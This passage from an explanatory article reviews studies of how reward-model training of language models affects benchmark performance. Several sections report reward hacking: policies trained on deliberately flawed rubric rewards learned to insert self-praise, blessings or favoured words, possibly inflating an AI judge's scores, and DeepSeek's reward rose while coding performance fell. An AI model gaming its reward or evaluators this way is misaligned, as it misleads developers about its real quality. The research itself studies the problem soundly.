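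The researchers also found that rejection sampling kept better benchmark scores than DPO at the same reward, so a given reward can come with different benchmark losses even when the starting model is the same. They didn't consider the comparison fair, because DPO never optimises the reward model's score. Elsewhere, they report that DPO caused a smaller alignment tax than other methods. The two findings are compatible, since DPO also reached a lower reward in their plots.

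### Different rewards for the same model

The choice of reward makes a large difference too. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) trained the same SFT model with PPO against several rewards, using prompts from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for studying preference training. Two of the rewards were learned reward models, UltraRM-13B and StarlingRM-34B. Kim and Seo built the others by hand to see which simple features could reproduce the effects of a strong reward model.

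The simplest reward was the number of words in the response divided by 100. The second multiplied this by the share of three-word sequences that were unique, to discourage repetition. The third also multiplied by a relevance score from a trained text encoder that compared the response with the question.

The final version kept the third reward for open-ended questions. For factual questions, it dropped the length term and measured how closely the response matched a reference answer. GPT-4 sorted the questions into the two groups. The last two rewards are partly learned because they use the encoder, although they don't use a model fitted to preferences.

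Kim and Seo measured in-distribution gain with AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with another model's answers. They measured general ability with Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI), a collection of language tasks with written instructions. SuperNI uses ROUGE-L, which scores a response by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference answer.

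| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Relevant sentences (%) | SuperNI (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 23.2 | 88.2 | 34.9 |
| UltraRM-13B | 34.1 | 85.1 | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM-34B | 44.0 | 87.3 | 17.3 |
| Length | 24.1 | 64.5 | 7.4 |
| Length, less repetition | 41.6 | 81.3 | 13.1 |
| Length, less repetition, relevance | 41.5 | 84.8 | 22.6 |
| Separate rewards by question type | 37.2 | 86.4 | 34.9 |

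Training on StarlingRM-34B produced the highest in-distribution win rate but halved the SuperNI score, a drop of 17.6 points. The answers stayed almost as relevant as before, so a policy can lose much of its general ability without overoptimising its reward. The loss occurred even though StarlingRM was the study's gold reward, the standard that Kim and Seo used to check the hand-built rewards.

With the length reward, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of training, although the responses kept earning more reward for length. This is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues described. The final model's win rate was only 0.9 points above the SFT model's, while its SuperNI score had fallen by 27.5 points.

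Among the hand-built rewards, those that tracked the gold score more closely also preserved more of the SuperNI score. On AlpacaFarm, the rank correlation between the training reward and the gold score was −0.58 for length alone, and rose to 0.63, 0.86 and 0.97 as the researchers added features. But a more accurate reward did not always preserve more general ability. StarlingRM matches the gold score by definition, and its policy scored lower on SuperNI than two of the hand-built policies.

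RewardBench, which tests whether a reward scores the better of two responses higher, doesn't support that conclusion either. StarlingRM's accuracy was 85.1%, UltraRM's was 70.6% and the final hand-built reward's was 59.5%. Their SuperNI results were in the opposite order. Three rewards are too few to establish a trend, but they show that accuracy on preference pairs doesn't guarantee a small loss.

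Treating question types differently seems to have mattered more. The final hand-built reward raised the win rate by 14 points without lowering the SuperNI score. When Kim and Seo assigned the question types at random, the SuperNI score fell to 28.4, so the benefit depended on matching the reward to the question type. The hand-built reward had an advantage on SuperNI because it used reference answers during training, and SuperNI also scores responses against reference answers.

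Longer responses probably explain some of the losses. In parallel runs on Anthropic's data, the average response grew from 126 tokens to 220 with StarlingRM and to 351 with the length reward. ROUGE-L penalises extra words, as F1 does, so a correct 20-word sentence scores only about 10 points out of 100 when the reference answer is "yes". The SuperNI scores therefore don't show how much of the loss came from forgetting and how much from wordier answers.

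### Rewards with a deliberate flaw

Kim and Seo's rewards differed in many ways at once. In a more controlled experiment, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one known flaw at a time to a learned reward. An AI judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second AI judge checked for an irrelevant feature. The training reward was

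$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where J_clean is the ordinary rubric score, and b is 1 if the response contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing and praise for the response itself. Because the researchers recorded the two scores separately, they could see when the policy was earning its reward from the flaw. This behaviour is called reward hacking.

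They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and health questions from HealthBench. They used GRPO, an on-policy method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Six of the eight combinations of dataset and flaw led to reward hacking, in which the training reward rose while the clean score levelled off or fell. The two exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and formatting on HealthBench, perhaps because the model rarely produced those features and needed longer to discover them.

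The amount of training before hacking began varied widely, from 68 steps to 478. Wang and colleagues dated the start to when two things had happened: the biased score had pulled away from the clean score, and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They then looked for an explanation in the first 60 steps, before any run showed hacking. For each feature they calculated an odds ratio:

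$$\text{OR} = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

Here p is the share of good responses (those with a clean score above 0.5) that contain the feature, and q is the share of the other responses that contain it. On VerInstruct, the favoured words had an odds ratio of 1.09, so they were slightly more common in good responses, and hacking began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in good responses, with an odds ratio of 0.53, and hacking didn't begin until step 478. Training for quality may therefore encourage an irrelevant feature that is more common in good answers, making it easier for the model to find the flaw in the reward.

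Wang and colleagues also trained a model on each dataset without the added flaw. The table compares these clean runs with the runs that led to hacking. For VerInstruct, the in-domain test is a strict instruction-following test, and for the health models it is HealthBench itself. Arena-Hard consists of difficult user requests, and an AI judge compares the model's answers with another model's. WritingBench tests writing.

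| Training data | Model | In-domain | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| | Clean reward | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| | Favoured words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| | Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| | Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench | Before training | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| | Clean reward | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| | Favoured words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
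| | Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| | Blessings | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

Every model that learned to exploit a flaw did worse on its in-domain test than the clean run. On VerInstruct, all three also did worse than before training. On HealthBench, the models trained with favoured words and blessings still did slightly better than the starting model, so for them reward hacking reduced the benefit of training without removing it.

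The self-praising VerInstruct model lost 8 points on instruction following, but its Arena-Hard score was 10.5, about the same as before training, while the clean run's score fell to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tricks may also raise the scores given by Arena-Hard's AI judge. If so, a stable score on a general benchmark could also result from reward hacking.

WritingBench scores did fall in all six hacked models. They also fell in both clean runs, from 4.5 to 4.4 and 4.1, so training slightly reduced measured writing ability even without the added flaw. These are single runs of one small model, and differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise. The flaws were also artificial, although DeepSeek encountered reward hacking with an ordinary learned reward while developing R1.

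### When the reward predicts a general loss

The learned reward is most useful as a warning of lost general ability within a single run, where the starting model, reward and algorithm stay the same. In the OpenLLaMA runs, translation and reading scores reliably fell as the reward rose. A developer who had measured that relationship could use it to decide when to stop training, but would need to measure it separately for each ability, since common-sense accuracy didn't change in the same way.

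Reward is a poor guide to differences in general ability between runs that use different reward models. The models' scores have no common scale, and comparing win rates instead doesn't solve the problem. Two of Kim and Seo's hand-built rewards produced almost identical win rates, 41.6% and 41.5%, but SuperNI scores of 13.1 and 22.6. The behaviour each reward encouraged mattered more than the improvement in win rate. Losses are easiest to predict when the reward favours behaviour that a benchmark penalises, such as long answers to questions with short reference answers.

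Evidence of overoptimisation doesn't settle the question either. It's a good reason to stop training, because the intended behaviour is no longer improving, but general scores may already have fallen by then or may hardly have changed. None of these experiments tracked both general benchmarks and an independent measure of quality throughout the same run. Kim and Seo followed the gold score during training but reported SuperNI only for the finished models, and the OpenLLaMA researchers followed the benchmarks without a gold score. It's therefore still unclear whether general scores usually start to fall before or after quality peaks.

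## What do stage-by-stage comparisons of later models show?

The comparisons from 2022 and 2023 mostly measured the combined effect of all training after pretraining, so a gain or loss could have come from any stage. Some developers have since published scores for checkpoints saved between stages. Readers can use these scores to examine the stage that used a learned reward separately, although that stage often used verifiable rewards too.

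General scores mostly stayed level or rose during these stages. Developers reported losses only on hard mathematics and coding problems and in following precise instructions.

### PPO and DPO from the same starting model

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started their runs from the same SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2. They varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts. For PPO, they used a reward model trained on one of five preference datasets. The table shows results in six categories. Factuality is the MMLU score, reasoning combines school mathematics problems (GSM8K) with a set of hard reasoning tasks, and coding combines two Python tests.

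| Preference data for the PPO reward | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| StackExchange | 55.1 | 47.8 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 92.6 | 47.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 55.2 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 | 79.4 | 49.7 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 54.9 | 48.6 | 45.9 | 58.0 | 92.8 | 47.0 |
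| Nectar | 55.2 | 51.2 | 45.6 | 60.1 | 92.6 | 47.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 56.0 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 71.5 | 91.8 | 54.4 |

Coding scores rose with all five rewards, reasoning scores never fell, and factuality stayed within 0.6 points of the SFT model's score. The only large loss was in safety, which fell by 12.4 points when the reward model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare chatbots' answers. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic responses. If so, the loss came from the volunteers' preferences, which the reward model learned correctly.

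DPO did worse than PPO on some skills when trained on the same preference data. It lowered coding scores on three of the five datasets, and on Nectar the score fell to 39.0, compared with 45.6 for PPO. Averaged over the datasets, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Coding losses measured with DPO may therefore overstate those PPO would cause. The PPO models were also much more likely to write out their working on mathematics problems without being shown how, which may explain some of their advantage in reasoning.

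Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the policy's GSM8K accuracy from 53.0% to 58.0%, but its average over all categories rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Of the four reward models compared, the one with the best RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average. This agrees with Kim and Seo's finding that accuracy on preference pairs poorly predicts general scores. Choosing prompts that resembled the mathematics test improved mathematics scores but made little or no difference overall.

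### Qwen3

Qwen3 is a family of open models from Alibaba with two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and in non-thinking mode it answers straight away. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, published scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after each of its last three stages of training:

- Reasoning reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards on 3,995 problems.
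- Mode fusion was supervised fine-tuning that taught the model to answer in either mode.
- General reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following, tool use and open-ended conversation.

The general stage combined three kinds of reward, two of them learned. Fixed rules scored tasks such as following a required format. For some tasks, an older Qwen model compared the response with a reference answer. When there was no reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the response.

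| Test | Thinking, after reasoning RL | Thinking, after mode fusion | Thinking, after general RL | Non-thinking, after mode fusion | Non-thinking, after general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| ToolUse (in-house) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
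| AIME'24 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

(MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of part of MMLU, GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA, and LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming problems.)

Over the last two stages, the thinking-mode score fell by 2.4 points on AIME'24 and by 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. Mode fusion, which came before general reinforcement learning, accounted for 1.9 of the points lost on AIME'24 and 1.2 of those lost on LiveCodeBench. The team had tried to prevent losses at that stage by having the model itself write the thinking-mode examples and keeping only selected responses.

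The remaining drop of half a point on AIME'24 is too small to count as evidence of a loss. The competition has 30 questions, and the team sampled 64 answers to each. If p is the average share of correct answers, the standard error from this sampling is

$$\text{SE} \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{30 \times 64}}$$

with the largest possible value when all the questions are equally hard for the model. This comes to about 0.9 points for one score and 1.25 for the difference between two. The fall during mode fusion is at least one and a half times its standard error, so it's more likely to be real, though still not certain. LiveCodeBench is the better evidence that general reinforcement learning had a cost in thinking mode, with a fall of 1.5 points.

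In non-thinking mode, the general stage raised scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME'24. The same parameter update was therefore followed by a small loss on competition mathematics in thinking mode and a gain in non-thinking mode, which suggests that the training did not simply erase some of the model's mathematical ability.

The gains elsewhere were much larger. IFEval rose by 6.6 points in thinking mode, and the in-house test of tool use rose by 15.1. On another in-house test, the model's score for switching modes at a user's request rose from 88.7 to 98.9. These tests measure skills close to those the general stage rewarded, so the gains are better described as in-distribution than as side effects.

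The Qwen team thought that training on a wider range of tasks might have weakened the model's specialised ability to solve hard problems. It accepted the loss in exchange for a more versatile model. Alibaba later went back to separate thinking and non-thinking versions, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dedicated thinking models did significantly better than the combined ones in thinking mode. This difference doesn't measure how much ability was lost through general reinforcement learning, because the dedicated models didn't have to learn two modes and may have differed in other ways.

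### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a pipeline that alternates fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The developers first fine-tuned a pretrained model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. They then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for mathematics, coding and logic, plus a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. After a second round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, they ran a final stage of reinforcement learning with both verifiable and learned rewards.

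The learned rewards came from two models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference. The chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer longer ones. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. During reinforcement learning, the helpfulness model scored only the final part of a response, not the reasoning before it.

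The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek added the general prompts and preference-based rewards only for the last 400.

| Test | After first fine-tuning | After reasoning RL | After second fine-tuning | After mixed RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| DROP | 89.8 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
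| Chinese SimpleQA | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

(SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and Codeforces is a site for programming competitions.)

For the second round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model instead of continuing from the reasoning checkpoint. A fall from the second column to the third, such as the 3.3 points on SimpleQA, is therefore a difference between two separately fine-tuned models. The last two columns show one model before and after the mixed stage, which started from the model in the third column.

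During the mixed stage, scores rose on 17 of the 20 benchmarks in DeepSeek's full table. MMLU and MMLU-Redux each fell by 0.2 points, and Chinese SimpleQA fell by 3.2. The largest gains were on tests of user preference, with Arena-Hard up by 16.7 points and AlpacaEval 2.0 up by 25.5. DeepSeek calls the improvements in mathematics and coding marginal, although the Codeforces rating rose by 283, and attributes their small size to the extensive reasoning training in earlier stages.

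These results don't show that the learned rewards preserved mathematical ability, because the stage also trained the model on reasoning problems with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's table also has no checkpoint from step 1,300, just before the preference rewards began, so the 1.7-point rise on AIME could be a gain of 3 points followed by a loss of 1.3, or a steady improvement throughout.

Another experiment suggests that training on a learned reward can reduce performance. When DeepSeek trained with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking and warns that more training steps with a preference-based reward may lead to it. For the released model, it limited such training to a few hundred steps.

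The published graph shows a general ability, measured by Codeforces, falling as the learned helpfulness reward rises. But Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness, so the graph can't establish that the helpful answers themselves got worse. Without a parallel run that leaves out the helpfulness reward, we also can't tell how much of the decline that reward caused.

DeepSeek ran a controlled test of the reward for keeping to one language. This reward is the share of words in the intended language, a fixed calculation rather than a learned score. With it, a 7-billion-parameter model stayed about level on mathematics and got slightly worse at coding, so a side effect of this kind doesn't require a learned reward.

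### Nemotron-Cascade

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models are useful evidence because their RLHF stage relied almost entirely on a learned reward. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, then applied reinforcement learning to one domain at a time. They started with RLHF, then ran stages with verifiable rewards for instruction following, mathematics and coding, and finished with a stage for software engineering.

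The reward model had 72 billion parameters and learned from 82,000 preference pairs, some from public datasets and some that the team built with DeepSeek models. RLHF ran for about 800 steps with no KL penalty. The only other reward term was a penalty for mixing languages in answers to English prompts.

The team left mathematics and competitive programming prompts out of RLHF because it expected a reward model to judge such answers less reliably than the fixed checks in the later stages would. In early experiments that kept the mathematics prompts, performance on AIME25 dropped by 2%. If that means two percentage points, the drop is only 0.6 of a question on a 30-question test, which is weak evidence on its own. Without those prompts, AIME25 scores rose after RLHF in all three models tested.

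| Test | 8B before RLHF | 8B after RLHF | 14B before RLHF | 14B after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.6 | 83.9 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 71.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 76.9 | 93.1 |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 69.8 | 56.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 38.8 |

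(These are the thinking-only models. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real software bugs.)

LiveCodeBench rose by about 10 points, although RLHF had used no competitive programming prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter and less repetitive responses. The reward model scored only the part after the reasoning, but if the reasoning wasn't finished within 12,000 tokens, it usually gave the whole unfinished response a low score. This taught the policy to reach an answer sooner. The SFT models had tended to ramble, and the small and medium-sized ones left 15–20% of AIME answers unfinished at a 32,000-token limit. The scores in the table use a 64,000-token limit, which should leave fewer answers unfinished, but some of the improvement may still come from finishing more answers rather than from better programming.

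IFEval scores fell by 20.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 13.6 for the larger one. The reward model gave higher scores to responses with qualities that people like, and these can conflict with an exact instruction, such as a word limit. Wang and colleagues also say that the RLHF prompts resembled IFEval's, so the behaviour learned in RLHF carried over easily.

IFEval scores rose in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 during the stage that used learned rewards. But Qwen3's stage also used fixed rules to reward instruction following, and DeepSeek's training included instruction-following data. Nemotron-Cascade trained on checkable instructions in a separate stage after RLHF, which raised IFEval to 83.3 and 81.3. Any change in IFEval during Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF stage is therefore a side effect, while Qwen3's general stage trained the model on something close to what IFEval measures.

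The repair also lowered Arena-Hard scores by 3.6 points for the smaller model and 2.9 for the larger one, and GPQA Diamond scores by 2.1 and 1.2 points. For these models, the instruction-following stage combined the fixed checks with the reward model's score, because training on the checks alone had lowered Arena-Hard scores more in early experiments.

### Two studies from 2026

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI could train a model for good behaviour without reducing its capabilities. They replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with conversations about difficult situations in health, law, business and other fields. In one kind of task, for example, the model had to plan a risky firmware update in safe stages. Each conversation had its own written criteria for a good response,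 covering traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. A fixed check can't apply criteria like these, so a language model probably graded the responses to produce the reward.

The comparison model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computation, but only on the standard mix.

| Test | Standard mix | With 5% beneficial-trait data | Difference in points (95% interval) |
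|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.715 | 0.762 | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 0.662 | 0.710 | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.234 | 0.305 | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

Noise in the test results could explain the other two gains, but the gains on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro are too large for that. Those two gains are also surprisingly large for such a small change to the data, and Jagadeesh and colleagues don't explain them. Because there was only one run of each kind, some of the difference could come from ordinary variation between training runs.

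This comparison doesn't include the pre-RL checkpoint, so both models may have got worse during reinforcement learning, with the new data only reducing the decline. The study does show that replacing 5% of this mix didn't measurably lower scores on these four tests, which is useful to a developer choosing between the two mixes.

The researchers also trained a model on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness. This model did not improve significantly over the baseline on ten tests of alignment and health, while training with the original reward significantly improved scores on seven of them. So those gains depended on the reward, not just the conversations. The gains on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro have no such control, so they could have come from either the reward or the conversations.

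Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, did compare their model with the pre-RL checkpoint. They trained Ling-3.0-Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model from Ant Group, to build interactive web applications. They first fine-tuned it for this task, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that worked in steps. An application with an invalid format or faulty source code scored 0, and one that would fail when run scored 0.1. Otherwise, a language model judged it against a list of required behaviours, and the reward was

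$$R = 0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - P)$$

where P is the total penalty for unmet requirements, capped just below 1. An application that did everything required scored 1. This is mostly a learned reward, because a language model judges how the application would behave by reading its code.

The pass rate on MiniAppBench, which tests the same kind of task, rose from 26.85% to 41.25%. None of the five general benchmarks fell:

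| Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.80 | 28.00 |
| Multi-IF (instructions over several turns) | 74.30 | 75.95 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 49.20 | 51.40 |
| AA-Omniscience (reliability of knowledge) | 18.67 | 20.50 |
| AIME 2026 | 82.14 | 82.40 |

This supports the claim that a large in-distribution gain doesn't have to come with a general loss. It is weaker evidence that the training improved other skills, since the gains are about 2 points or less and the table has no error estimates. The comparison also begins after a round of fine-tuning for web applications. If that fine-tuning lowered the general scores, reinforcement learning might only have recovered some of the loss. Jin and colleagues don't report scores on these five tests from before the fine-tuning.

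Their method also had the language model locate the code responsible for each failure, and training gave those tokens up to three times the normal weight in poor responses. With the stepped reward alone, the MiniAppBench pass rate was 33.00%. The researchers report general benchmark results only for the full method, so the extra weighting's effect on general abilities is unknown.

### Why the stage totals are hard to interpret

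| Stage | Learned reward | Other rewards in the stage | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 with PPO | Preference reward model | None | Pre-RL checkpoint |
| Qwen3, general RL | Preference reward model, AI grader with reference answers | Fixed rules | Checkpoint before the stage |
| DeepSeek-R1, mixed RL | Helpfulness and safety models, last 400 steps | Fixed checks on reasoning, language consistency | Checkpoint before the stage |
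| Nemotron-Cascade, RLHF | Preference reward model | Language-mixing penalty | Pre-RL checkpoint |
| OpenAI's beneficial-trait training | Probably an AI grader, on 5% of the data | Standard mix, undisclosed | Separate model with equal compute |
| Ling-3.0-Flash | AI judgements against a rubric | Format check | Pre-RL checkpoint |

For Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the prompts, rewards and amount of training all changed between stages, so we can't tell from the scores at each stage whether the preference models caused the small losses or kept other scores stable. Continued training on mathematics problems with reliably checked answers, for example, may keep a model's AIME score stable even if the learned reward tends to lower it.

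The Tülu 2 and Nemotron-Cascade results are more informative about learned rewards, since verifiable rewards played little or no part. Scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding mostly held steady or improved in both studies, so training against a preference model does not always cause losses as large as InstructGPT's. But neither study repeated the reading and translation tests on which InstructGPT's losses were greatest, and both started from models that had already been extensively fine-tuned.

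Published recipes are also a favourable sample, because their developers had already found and avoided some of the damage. DeepSeek kept its preference-based training short because of reward hacking, and NVIDIA removed mathematics prompts after seeing a loss in performance. The failed experiments better indicate what might happen to a developer who trains for longer or uses a reward model on prompts it can't score reliably, but they get only a sentence or a single graph in papers with dozens of tables.

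Separating the causes would require runs that start from the same checkpoint and differ in only one respect. OpenAI's helpfulness control isolated the effect of the reward, and NVIDIA's early experiments nearly isolated the effect of the prompts, but neither included a full set of general benchmarks. The Tülu 2 experiments varied one component at a time and included general scores. Across different choices of preference data, the safety score varied by more than 13 points, while factuality barely changed.

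## Why can training on one reward change unrelated abilities?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters to make some responses to the training prompts more likely and others less likely. The model uses the same parameters to answer every other prompt, so its responses to those can change too. It may get worse at a task, or it may still give the right answer but in a form that a benchmark marks wrong.

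Most experiments on why this happens compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and they usually find that reinforcement learning does less damage to unrelated abilities. But these experiments mostly used verifiable rewards, so their results may not apply to learned rewards.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL-penalised objective has an exact best solution, which Lambert derives step by step. For a single prompt, let π_ref(y) be the starting probability of response y, r(y) its reward and β the price of moving away from the starting model. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

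$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\,r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now define a second policy, π*, by multiplying each starting probability by e^(r/β) and dividing by the total so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

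$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The starting model usually replies "Canberra", sometimes gives a hedged answer such as "I believe it's Canberra, but please check", and sometimes says "Sydney". The reward favours only the hedged answer, and β is 0.5:

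| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Multiplier | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Hedged and correct | 0.2 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.65 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Accuracy would fall from 60% to 26% under a grader that accepts only the exact answer "Canberra", but the chance that the response contains the right city rises from 80% to 91%. The short answer becomes less likely because longer correct answers become more likely and the probabilities must sum to one. It stays three times as likely as the wrong answer because the two have equal rewards.

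The size of the shift depends heavily on β. The hedged answer's probability would reach only 40% with β at 1, but would pass 99.9% with β at 0.1. Real training stops after a limited number of steps and may not reach the optimum, but it pushes the probabilities toward it.

### From training prompts to other prompts

The formula gives a separate solution for each training prompt. If the policy were a lookup table with its own entry for every prompt, training on trivia questions would have no effect on translation. In a neural network, a small training step changes the log-probability of a response y′ to some other prompt x′ by roughly

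$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta J$$

where η is the step size. Each gradient (∇) is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise a quantity fastest. If the two directions partly agree, the response to the other prompt becomes more likely. If they partly conflict, it becomes less likely. A step that encourages hedging on trivia might therefore encourage hedging in translations, and the objective doesn't include a term to prevent it.

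Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this overlap in a small image-recognition network in *RL's Razor*. They calculated which direction of change in the network's weights would most increase its error on an earlier task, then compared that direction with each step of training on a new task. Steps that changed the policy more on the new task tended to align more closely with the direction that increased error on the earlier one.

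Carry-over can also help. In an experiment Lambert describes, Chu and colleagues trained a model to navigate city streets using compass directions, then tested it using left and right instead. On this test, the model chose the correct move 80.8% of the time before training, 91.8% after reinforcement learning, and 1.3% after SFT.

### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. Their reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The SFT runs used the same prompts with example responses, which came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

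A method that learns less might also forget less, so a fair comparison has to match the two methods on how much they learned. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted accuracy on the new task against scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and IFEval. As accuracy on the new task rose, the unrelated scores barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. They fell most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains in accuracy came with large losses on the benchmarks. Using larger models didn't remove the trade-off, since SFT on chemistry showed the same pattern at 7 and 14 billion parameters.

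*Retaining by Doing* found a similar difference in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on one of three tasks: checkable instructions, MMLU questions or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model writes an equation that reaches a target number. It was then tested on the tasks it hadn't trained on, plus competition mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the paper's two larger models. REINFORCE is a simpler on-policy method than GRPO. A negative loss means the average on the other tasks rose.

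| Model | Trained on | SFT: gain | Loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain | Loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
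| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

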